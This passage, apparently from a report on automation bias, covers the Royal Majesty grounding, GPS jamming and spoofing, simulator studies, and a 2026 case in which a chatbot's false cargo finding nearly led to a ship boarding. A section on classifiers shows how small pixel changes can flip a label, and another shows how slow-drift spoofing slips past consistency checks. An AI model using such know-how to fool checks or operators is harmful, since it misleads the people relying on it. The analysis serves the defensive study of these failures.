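The ship also carried Loran-C, a radio navigation system with its own receiver and land-based transmitters. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, and investigators found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The navigator expected the two systems to differ by at most one mile near Bermuda. If the GPS error grew steadily to 17 miles, it would have passed that limit after about two hours. The second officer said that he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS. The chief officer said that he compared the two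 at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. The error should have been about 14 miles by then, which is hard to reconcile with his account. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

More signs came as the ship neared land.

| Time on 10 June | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appears where the chief officer expects the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | He takes it for that buoy without confirming it by eye |
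| 20:30 and shortly after | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights, to port | The second officer acknowledges the reports and takes no action |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master that he has seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and takes no action |
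| 22:20 | The ship veers suddenly | The second officer switches to manual steering |

The master felt the ship heel and ran to the bridge. He switched on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, and ordered a hard turn. The ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. No one had recognised the false position early enough to prevent the grounding.

The chief officer had a better reason to believe the position than the table shows. The target was probably a buoy marking a wreck, about 15 miles west-southwest of the one he expected. The ship was off its track by roughly the same distance and direction, so the wrong buoy appeared on the radar about when and where the right one should have. He could have discovered this coincidence by identifying the buoy, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, and he considered the displays sufficient confirmation.

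The second officer had much better evidence that something was wrong. The red lights were on radio towers not normally visible from the traffic lanes, some 30 miles away. He explained his false report about the buoy by saying that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. So he had noticed that the buoy was missing but attributed its absence to the wrong cause, which is close to strong automation bias. His false report also hid the missing buoy from the master, who had specifically asked about it.

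The echo sounder's alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it could not give this warning because someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbour. The NTSB estimated that the normal setting might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have displayed the depth on his console by pressing a button.

The ship grounded about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal. The NTSB says the crew failed to detect the error for "more than 34 hours", which is closer to the time between leaving the pier and the grounding.

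Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about circular reasoning applies less here than in many accidents, because the officers' testimony shows which sources they did not consult. But overreliance was only one of the probable causes the NTSB named, along with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. A louder alarm might have prevented the accident with the same crew, but the installer never connected one to the receiver's external alarm switch.

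### Out of the loop

The NTSB attributed the missed signs partly to the officers' role. Watch officers once gathered information about the ship's surroundings and used it to control the ship, but the officers on the *Royal Majesty* mostly monitored equipment that did this for them. People removed from active control are slower to detect a failure and less able to take over afterwards, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

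Operators who check less lose some situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control participants had kept. The experimenters thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which participants received conclusions without working them out.

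This would explain why a person can watch a display attentively and still be slow to respond when it fails. An officer who fixes the ship's position from landmarks has to predict where each landmark should be, and a landmark in the wrong place contradicts that prediction at once. Someone who reads the position off a screen may have made no such prediction. Endsley separates detecting a failure from working out what state the system is in, and an operator who is out of the loop may have trouble with both. Even a loud alarm may solve only the detection problem.

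Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014) point out in *Engaging with highly automated driving* that being in "the loop" could mean physically controlling the vehicle, paying attention to the driving task, or both. The distinction also matters on a ship's bridge. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted a position every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the receiver, so the work gave them no independent knowledge of where they were. An operator's work therefore has to draw on information that could contradict the aid, rather than just keep the operator busy.

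In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the Automated Highway System* (1999), De Waard and three colleagues had twenty people drive a simulator both normally and with automation controlling the car. In one automated condition the system failed, and drivers had to take over speed control to avoid an uncomfortably small gap of 0.1 metres. Only half of them did. Some of those drivers may have done so too late, so at most half took over in time.

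Drivers also showed less physiological activation and reported less mental effort when the car was automated, as expected of people out of the loop. But they rated the condition with the failure as the riskiest. Some of those who never took over may therefore have noticed the danger and either expected the system to deal with it or not known what to do. Drivers gave these ratings after the rides, so the ratings cannot show what they understood at the time. More drivers might also have braked in a real car, where they would have feared a crash.

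### Measuring the delay

Experimenters measure detection delay by introducing a fault at a known time and recording when the participant responds. The choice of response determines which stages the measurement covers. An eye tracker can show when someone first looked at the relevant gauge, but not whether they took in the reading. A spoken report can show when they recognised the problem. Braking or steering comes later, so a delay measured to that point also includes the time needed to choose and carry out the action. Two experiments can therefore report different delays even if their participants recognised the fault equally quickly.

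A bigger difficulty is how to count people who never respond. Suppose ten people use aid A and all notice a failure, after 20 seconds on average. Ten others use aid B. Five of them notice after 12 seconds on average, and the other five have still not noticed when the trial ends at 60 seconds. If the experimenter averages only the people who noticed, B seems 8 seconds faster, even though half its users missed the failure. Counting the other five at 60 seconds raises B's average to 36 seconds. That is still too low, because those five would have needed more than 60 seconds and might never have noticed.

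An average response time in De Waard's emergency condition would also leave out half the drivers, the half that matters most for safety. This omission makes heavy reliance look harmless. If reliance turns slow detections into misses, the slowest people drop out of the average, so the average can fall while performance gets worse.

Statisticians call such observations censored, because the true time is known only to exceed some limit. The usual remedy is to report the share of people who have detected the fault by each point in time, which includes everyone. In the example, all of A's users but only half of B's had noticed by the end of the trial. A median can also work if more than half the participants respond, because it does not depend on how late the others were. A detection rate alone, as in the 1993 monitoring experiment, includes the people who missed the fault but does not distinguish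 a detection after two seconds from one after two minutes.

The start of a detection delay must be chosen as carefully as its end. On the *Royal Majesty*, the delay was 33 and a half hours from the first warning on the receiver, but less than two hours from the lookouts' first report of strange lights. Both figures are correct, but they measure different failures. The longer delay includes a day in which the crew did not read the instruments, while the shorter one mostly reflects a refusal to believe the lookouts' reports. Researchers must make the same choice of starting point in spoofing experiments.

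## What jamming, spoofing and deception do to detection

The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, from the moment it lost the satellite signal, so any officer who read the display could have found the fault. If someone had been spoofing the ship, the same screen would have shown a normal satellite fix, and even a careful reader would have seen nothing wrong. A system's long record of reliability also becomes a poor guide to its current accuracy once an adversary starts to interfere.

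### A good record in bad waters

Suppose an officer has stood 2,000 watches and found a false satellite position on two of them. The ship then enters waters where the position is false on one watch in five. After five watches there, including one with a false position that the officer caught, the officer's lifetime rate is 3 in 2,005, or 0.15%. The true rate in these waters is 20%, more than 130 times as high. To estimate it properly, the officer would have to disregard the earlier watches on entering the area.

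Ordinary faults are mostly independent, since a loose cable on one ship does not affect another. Interference, however, may affect many vessels in a region simultaneously, according to Arora (2026), a loss-prevention director at the ship insurer UK P&I Club. Reports from other ships are therefore better evidence of whether the current position reading is correct than the officer's own experience.

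The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes an expert who told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming hit 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* gives a worldwide average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026. That average was up less than 1% from the previous quarter, but the number of vessels affected rose 11.7% to 124,235. These figures come from Windward, a maritime intelligence company, and depend on what it counts as an incident.

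GPS interference also affects ships far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that made radio calls late on 29 January 2026 as they approached the port of Long Beach.

Figures for aviation are older. Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, cites a UN Institute for Disarmament Research estimate that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024 and affected hundreds of flights. The significance of a sixfold rise is hard to judge without the starting level, but the institute's researcher also describes pilots relying on other instruments because their positioning systems gave the wrong location. The article also describes the concentration of maritime jamming in the Middle East in early 2026 as the highest on record.

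Showing that interference caused a particular accident is harder. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) cites a Lloyd's List Intelligence casualty report that attributes the grounding to GPS interference, because the ship's AIS track contains large jumps, including one to a spot 80 km inland. According to gCaptain, several vessels had reported interference in the Red Sea the day before, with disruption lasting hours. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, writes more cautiously that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing.

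None of these accounts is an official investigation, and an AIS track records what a ship broadcast, not what its officers believed. An officer would surely notice a position 80 km inland. The crew may have known that GPS was useless and made some other mistake, or a subtler error may have misled them at the critical moment. Similarly, RNT Foundation's *Governments Start Asking Shipping The Uncomfortable Questions On GNSS Spoofing* (2026) attributes the collision of the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* to spoofing, but the foundation is an advocacy group and its post is not an investigation.

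### Clean data and slow drift

Operators learn from ordinary faults what the absence of an alarm means. Suppose a receiver raises an alarm in 90% of ordinary faults but in only 5% of spoofing attacks, and almost never when all is well. Silence then cuts the odds of an ordinary fault by about 90%, but the odds of spoofing by only about 5%. A ship's officer who treats the two alike will be far too confident that there is no spoofing when no alarm sounds.

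Even jamming can go unnoticed when it is weak. Shaw describes live trials some years ago on vessels of Trinity House, the lighthouse authority for England and Wales. Jamming too weak to block GPS completely caused a position error that grew slowly until it affected the autopilot and changed the ship's course, but no alarm sounded on the bridge. Stronger jamming was less dangerous because it blocked the signal altogether and set off the alarms.

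The patrol ship example shows why a slow error is hard to see. If its two-mile error builds up over an hour, the false position moves east by about 62 metres a minute. A test that compares each position with the one predicted a minute earlier, and allows a difference of 100 metres, will never trigger. On the chart, the drift looks like a two-knot current. The autopilot steers west to correct for this imaginary current, so the screen shows the ship on its planned line while the ship actually moves west of it.

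A check against something fixed works better because the error accumulates. If a radar range from a headland can reveal a discrepancy of a quarter of a mile, the first sign appears after seven and a half minutes. If the officer relies on the echo sounder and the seabed is flat, the first sign may take much longer to appear. The start of the detection delay in a drift attack therefore depends on which checks are available.

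Navigators also have a good reason to dismiss a small discrepancy. Kristić, Žuškin and colleagues observe in *Overreliance on ECDIS Technology* that navigators have to check a better source against worse ones. (ECDIS is the electronic chart display on a ship's bridge.) A satellite position is normally good to 5 or 10 metres. The international standard for radar allows an error of one degree in bearing, which is about 190 metres at six miles. An officer who finds a gap of 150 metres is therefore usually right to believe the satellites. The patrol ship's error would stay within the radar's margin for only three minutes, but an error that grew by 10 metres a minute would stay within it for 19 minutes. Kristić and colleagues suggest cross-checking by several methods.

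### One source behind several displays

Using several methods helps only if they can fail independently. Arora explains that the electronic chart, AIS, radar overlay and autopilot all take satellite data, and Kristić and colleagues report that the backup position source on most ships is a second satellite receiver. According to GPS World's *RIN report*, the Royal Institute of Navigation found the same dependence in other bridge equipment, in a study that drew on a survey of 300 captains and more than 100 experts.

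A second receiver is good protection against a fault in the first, but not against spoofing that affects both. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a fault in the main receiver at 1% and the chance of spoofing at another 1%, then sees that the second receiver agrees with the first. A broken receiver would agree with a working one perhaps once in a hundred times, so the chance of a fault falls to about 0.01%. Two spoofed receivers would agree every time, so the chance of spoofing remains at about 1%, and adding more receivers would not lower it.

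On the patrol ship, with its position two miles too far east, the officer would find the following.

| Source | Link to the satellite position | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic chart | Plots it directly | Ship on its planned track |
| Second receiver | Uses the same false signal | The same position |
| AIS broadcasts from vessels nearby | Their receivers use the same false signal | Broadcasts that match the radar echoes |
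| The aid's labels | Combine all of the above | Contacts identified as usual |
| Radar picture laid over the chart | Sets where the picture goes | Two coastlines, two miles apart |
| Echo sounder | None, but it sets which charted depth to compare | 20 metres where the chart shows 60 |
| Compass bearing of a lighthouse | None | A line that misses the displayed position, unless the light is due east or west |

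The third row is the most misleading. Suppose the false signal shifts the positions of the patrol ship and eight other vessels by the same two miles. The equal errors cancel out, so the aid matches all eight broadcasts to their echoes. Only the coaster, which is beyond the signal's reach, does not match. The eight vessels would match whether the patrol ship's position was true or false, so only the coaster's mismatch helps to show which it is. An operator who counts the eight matches as evidence can seem to have a strong case for blaming the coaster.

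In real attacks, the false signal often shifts vessels by different amounts, so AIS contacts appear in absurd places, which Arora lists among the signs of interference. Deception is most dangerous when it is uniform or when very few other ships are nearby.

The radar overlay is still one of the best checks for a false satellite position, even though it depends partly on that position. The equipment uses the satellite position to decide where on the chart to draw the radar picture, so a false position shifts the whole picture and the radar coastline no longer lines up with the charted one. A comparison can miss the error if everything being compared depends on the same false position, so the officer needs at least one source that the adversary has not affected.

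### Warnings that crews learn to ignore

Shipping has begun to adopt systems that detect interference and warn the crew. In October 2026 ClassNK, a Japanese ship classification society, revised its guidelines to cover vessels that carry these systems, PortNews reports. Whether crews heed the warnings will depend heavily on how often the warnings are correct.

If a detector catches 90% of spoofing and gives a false warning in 5% of hours without spoofing, only 15% of its warnings will be true on a route where spoofing occurs in 1% of hours. Most investigations will find nothing wrong, so the crew will probably start to silence the warnings. If the ship then enters waters where spoofing occurs in 20% of hours, 82% of the warnings will be true, so silencing them would now be a serious mistake, though it did little harm on the quiet route.

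An adversary can encourage the habit of ignoring alarms by jamming in brief bursts that do no damage. The bursts will set off alarms that are strictly correct, since the interference is real, but the crew will learn that nothing follows from them. The arithmetic shows why a crew would be tempted to ignore these alarms, but it doesn't measure how many crews do.

Too many alarms at once cause a different problem, overload. Shaw writes that when jamming blocked GPS completely in the Trinity House trials, several bridge systems raised alarms in quick succession and briefly overwhelmed the mariners. This can happen on the first night of a voyage, to a crew that takes every alarm seriously. Overload and loss of belief in alarms both lengthen the delay, but removing redundant alarms would help more with overload.

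### Student pilots in a flight simulator

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, studied thirty student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Seven were beginners without a licence, fourteen had a private licence or an instrument rating, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. Each flew three scenarios in a simulated Cessna 172.

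In the first case, false distances, times and headings drew the pilot towards the wrong airport in Fort Myers. In the second, on the approach to Tampa in poor visibility, a false heading led towards the parallel runway while the displayed speed rose. In the third, soon after take-off, the displayed speed fell to 60 knots and then to zero.

Pilots took 46.7 seconds on average to respond to the anomaly. Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, the intermediate group 46.9 and the advanced group 42.0. These averages are best read as a description of these thirty people. The paper reports a very strong statistical effect of experience (*F* = 221.9), but comparing the group numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three average times gives almost exactly the same figure, and that comparison does not test the effect of experience.

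The times also measure an early stage of detection, when the pilots had noticed that something was wrong but had not attributed it to spoofing. All of them seem to have assumed at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, and a quick response did not always lead to a correct diagnosis. The detection delay, as defined earlier, would be longer than 47 seconds, and some pilots never detected the spoofing.

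The pilots spent 70.7% of their observed viewing time on the primary flight display and the related track and time readings. Those who spent more time there tended to take longer to detect the anomaly, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and would account for only about 4% of the variation in detection time. A researcher timed their gaze with a stopwatch because the team had no eye-tracking equipment.

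Experience was also associated with better outcomes (*p* = 0.005). A flight counted as a failure if the spoofing misled the pilot or the pilot lost control of the situation. One analyst used unvalidated codes to judge whether each pilot showed signs of particular biases. Experienced pilots showed fewer signs of overconfidence, fixation on a few instruments and attachment to first assumptions, but signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for one's first idea, were about equally common at every experience level. Durieux and colleagues treat these codes as exploratory. Their finding that experienced pilots trusted GPS more is also weak, because its *p*-value of 0.055 is significant at the 10% threshold they chose but not at the usual 5%.

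The simulator could not falsify the moving map, which kept showing the aircraft's true position. In the first scenario, a pilot who compared the map with the flight display could see the deception at once, so an attack that also falsified the map would probably have taken longer to detect. But the experiment also left out alarms, backup systems and air traffic control, all of which might have helped pilots detect the deception.

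Another problem with the second and third scenarios is that they changed indicated airspeed, which GPS spoofing would not alter because a real Cessna measures it from air pressure. The researchers counted it as a failure if a pilot concluded that the airspeed indicator had broken and followed the wrong procedure. That conclusion was quite reasonable given the display, even if the procedure was not.

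### Naval teams on a simulated bridge

In the Portuguese Navy's study, *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions* (Castro, 2022), six piloting teams totalling 42 people were observed as they navigated the approach to Lisbon in a bridge simulator. The first leg had normal satellite signals for comparison. On the second, the displayed position jumped 600 metres to the west, and on the remaining legs jamming removed the signal.

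Five teams noticed the spoofing within three minutes, three of them immediately. The sixth took nine minutes and reported the false position throughout the leg. All six noticed the jamming within three minutes.

These times are much shorter than the day and a half on the *Royal Majesty*, and the routine of the bridge probably explains much of the difference. About every three minutes, the members of a piloting team in confined waters call out what they see through the window, on the radar and on the chart. If they always noticed a problem at the next round of reports, the average delay would be a minute and a half. The deception was also crude. It caused a sudden jump, which is much easier to notice than a drift, and alarms sounded, some of which pointed to the satellite receiver.

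Interference had no clear effect on how closely the teams kept to their predicted arrival time at each turn. Their average distance from the planned route rose by 60 to 80%, though the distances remained fairly small. But three teams kept to the route as well as before or better. The share of time that teams spent within 50 yards of the route showed no consistent change. No ship came close to grounding or collision.

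Evaluators were available for only two of the six teams, and graded one "marginally satisfactory" on procedure and the other "below standard". Two teams are far too few to support the claim in the conference version by Castro, Conceição and Campaniço Cavaleiro, in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, that this is strong evidence that following procedure improves performance. All six teams were assessed against a checklist of sensible actions after a disruption, and the two that completed the most items also navigated best. They kept fixing the ship's position by eye and entering the results on the electronic chart, while the others did so less often, stopped, or had hardly begun.

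After detecting the interference, several teams stopped trusting the satellite position on the chart but went on using AIS information, although every team had correctly answered on a questionnaire that AIS depends on satellites. Castro suggests that habit or concentration on the immediate task may have kept them from applying this knowledge. Some teams first assumed the operator had made a mistake, and some came to distrust the bridge equipment in general, including the radar, which the interference had not disabled. Two teams were slow to notice the later jamming because they had largely stopped using the electronic chart.

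All the teams went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice, fatigue and differences between the legs could explain some of the changes. Some teams lacked key members, and all had received a leaflet about the study a week beforehand, which may have made them more wary.

In an earlier trial with three groups of naval cadets, one group never noticed the spoofing. That group completed the most full report cycles because its members kept calling out false positions without interruption. Its chart operator also gave the highest rating of their own situational awareness. One group is only anecdotal evidence, but it is a reason not to judge a team by how smoothly it works, since a successful deception does not disrupt the team's routine.

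### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

A satellite receiver calculates a position from signals, whereas an AI classifier compares an input with patterns it has learned from examples. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that such a system will still give guidance when no known pattern applies.

Suppose the patrol ship's aid also has a camera and a classifier with two labels, "merchant" and "fishing". For each image it calculates a score for each label and converts the difference between them, *d*, into a percentage:

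confidence in the higher-scoring label = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

The aid converts the difference between the two labels' scores into a percentage, so a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Suppose the camera picks up a low uncrewed boat of a kind that was absent from the training images, and neither "fishing" nor "merchant" fits. If "fishing" scores 0.5 and "merchant" scores −3.5, the difference is 4 and the aid displays "fishing, 98%". The figure means only that "fishing" scored well above "merchant". Unless the designers add a way for the aid to decline, the two percentages add up to 100% even when neither label fits.

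An adversary can manipulate a classifier by making many small changes to an image, because their effects on the scores add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel contributes to the difference *d* with a weight of 0.01 in one direction or the other. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that favours "fishing" shifts *d* by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. A ship that the classifier labelled "merchant" with 73% confidence is now labelled "fishing" with 88%, though a person might not see any change in the image. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

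Good test results do not rule this out. Jatho and Kroll imagine a system that recognises targets with 98% accuracy, compared with 88% for a trained person, and ask whether an operator under fire would question it. If an adversary could fool that system on one image in ten, its accuracy would fall to about 88%, the same as the person's, but the operator would still remember it as 98% accurate.

More sensors may help, because a sound that does not match a picture can expose a decoy. But each sensor also gives an adversary another input to manipulate, and Jatho and Kroll considered it an open question whether the benefit outweighs the added exposure. They also expected operators to defer more readily to a system that uses more data than a person could take in.

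### From navigation displays to AI aids

Neither simulator study involved an AI aid, so applying their results to one is an inference. It seems safe to infer that two classifiers using one camera are no more independent than two displays using one receiver. People who blame an instrument or a colleague before they suspect deception on a ship's bridge will probably do the same at a target display. Crews also knew which equipment depended on satellites and still used it, so telling operators about a classifier's weaknesses may not be enough.

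Detection times for false positions do not carry over to false labels. A navigator can check a position against the depth of the water and the shape of the coast. When an aid wrongly labels a distant boat "hostile", the operator may have no comparable way to measure the boat's intent. A wrong label also need not start as a small error and grow, so a second look may show no more sign of a problem than the first.

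Spot checks are also much less useful when an adversary has manipulated a classifier. One good fix exposes spoofing that has shifted the ship's own position, but an adversary may need the classifier to be wrong about only one vessel. An officer who checks five of 40 contacts at random has a one in eight chance of picking that vessel. Otherwise, the officer will find five correct labels and trust the aid a little more.

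## Errors that pass through a military chain of decision

An officer on a patrol ship who doubts the AI aid's label for a vessel can check the vessel through binoculars, but a commander ashore usually has only the report. That report may go through a watch officer, an analyst and a staff writer, each of whom passes on a conclusion and leaves out most of the evidence for it.

The aid labelled the coaster "unidentified" because the patrol ship's satellite position was wrong by two miles. That label might reach a commander as follows.

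| Stage | What it passes on | What the next person no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aid | "Unidentified" | A broadcast two miles from the echo |
| Watch officer | "Unidentified vessel, no matching AIS broadcast" | The label depends on the patrol ship's own position |
| Analyst ashore | "Vessel not broadcasting on AIS" | There was a broadcast, but it did not match |
| Staff writer | "Vessel concealing its identity" | Nobody saw the vessel conceal anything |

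Each wording goes only a little further than the one before. Anyone on the ship could have discovered the false position by checking the echo sounder, but the text that reaches shore no longer mentions the two-mile gap, so even a wary commander has no particular reason to ask about it.

Doubts disappear as a report passes up the chain. Suppose a conclusion holds only if four independent judgements are all correct, and each has an 80% chance of being correct. The conclusion has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of being true. If the writer at each stage drops the word "probably", the commander receives the conclusion as fact, although it is more likely to be false than true.

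Keeping a probability in the report preserves some of the doubt but can hide disagreement. An opinion article that Head Topics summarises in *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* imagines an AI system advising President Obama before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. His advisers had seen much the same evidence and disagreed about it, but the system would have given him a single probability of 63.7%. An average of 64% could mean that every adviser said 64%, or that half said 95% and half said 33%, in which case he would want to know why the second group had doubts.

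A chain can also make one source look like several, as when a single satellite receiver feeds several displays. For example, a report might raise a commander's estimate of the chance that a ship is smuggling from 10% to 25%. If two other agencies then repeat the report without naming its origin, and the commander treats all three versions as independent, the estimate will rise to 75% without any new evidence.

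Finally, people may check less because they assume someone else has checked. Skitka's two-person crews caught no more of the aid's errors than people flying alone, and a longer chain could do worse than one person. Suppose three people handle a report, and each would catch an error 80% of the time if they felt solely responsible. If all three check that carefully and independently, the error gets past them in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. If each relies on the others and catches only 20% of errors, it gets past them in 0.8³, or 51%, of cases, compared with 20% for one careful person working alone.

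In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because they can then share the blame with it and with the superiors who authorised its use.

### The report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

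The account rests on people CNN did not name. CNN asked both the Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific about it, and neither replied. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* relays how many sources supported each claim.

| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
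| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community | One |

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and halted the operation.

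CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders have only its sources' word that the report was false. However, officials seem unlikely to have called off the operation if they still believed the report.

The first use of AI produced the error, and the second probably helped to hide it. Formatting adds no evidence, but it made the finding look like a document military decision-makers are used to trusting, as Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains. An analyst who had to write the report by hand might also have gone back to the manifest and noticed a gap.

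The officers who received the report may not have shown automation bias. If they couldn't tell from the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they thought they were trusting a colleague, and they may have had no contrary evidence available. The analyst is more likely to have shown it, but only if the material contradicted the chatbot's answer and the analyst could have recognised this. The accounts differ on how much of the material the analyst had handled. In Schuler's version, the chatbot combined the open and secret sources, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both.

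The chain worked in the sense that someone checked before anyone boarded the ship. That is reassuring if the review was a standard step before any boarding, but much less so if it happened only because one official felt uneasy. Either way, checking the report when it first arrived, before any aircraft had taken off, would have used fewer resources.

Retellings of CNN's story lose source information in the same way, though with less at stake. Ynetnews attributes the claim about boarding to all four sources, but it came from two. The Indian Express attributes the remarks "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people, while other outlets attribute both to one person. However many outlets carry the story, it rests on a single investigation by two journalists.

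None of these accounts mentions enemy deception. However, an adversary can add to open sources, so a planted cargo record might have started the same sequence.

The sources also described pressures that could produce more such errors. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, some veteran intelligence officials think AI has pushed analysts to produce and share intelligence faster, and several sources think younger analysts question the tools too little. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the output. The remarks about younger analysts are unnamed people's impressions of their colleagues, so they deserve less weight than the account of the incident.

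A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the same war has also entered the debate about AI in targeting. Nobody has established what part, if any, AI played in the strike, so it cannot count as evidence of automation bias. In September 2026, witnesses raised a wider concern, telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

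### Patriot in 2003

Human approval had already proved a weak safeguard in 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at those it identifies as threats. The paper draws on a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon.

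In one incident, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so the error did not come from the Patriot crew trusting their own system. The other two incidents involved misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

A classification can go wrong before any operator is involved. Patriot identifies an object from its location, speed and electronic emissions, and from its reply to a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query. If a friendly aircraft's reply does not get through, the system has to rely on the other evidence, which may fit an enemy equally well.

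In semi-automatic mode, Patriot identifies and ranks threats, but the operator must order each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. An operator who does nothing therefore spares a misidentified aircraft in semi-automatic mode but lets the system shoot it down in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. Confirming the attack would be a commission error if the crew could have found contrary evidence in time.

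The Defense Science Board also criticized Patriot's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy, which it thought unsuited to the mission. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training consisted of rote drills with too little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

The guidance made sense for ballistic missiles, because one travelling at 1,500 metres a second covers 60 kilometres in 40 seconds, which leaves almost no time for discussion. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes four minutes to cover the same distance. But if the system labels an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the crew will believe that they have only 40 seconds and lose time they could have used to question the label.

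This makes it hard to separate operator error from policy. A crew that trusts the system because the Army has drilled them to react quickly is doing what the Army asked. Kahn and colleagues therefore argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its doctrine and training. That seems right for Patriot, though it does not show how much each cause contributed. The Defense Science Board described a series of human and machine failures that combined.

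The US Navy gave people a larger role in its similar AEGIS system, but that did not prevent a worse disaster. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew did not seem to recognise the information, so this was probably not algorithm aversion, in which people decide to reject a system's output. People under extreme stress can fail to take in a correct output.

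A crew that distrusts its equipment must still decide what to do when time runs out. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might malfunction, and told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, they were to assume the contact was an enemy.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

We cannot tell from accidents how often soldiers follow bad advice, because the cases where they ignore it rarely make the news. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public who came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

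Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with either seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, they answered and then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which they could accept or ignore. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. In the other rounds, they received no advice.

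The main comparison used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

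The adjusted figures allow for sex, age, practice accuracy, AI background and trust in AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

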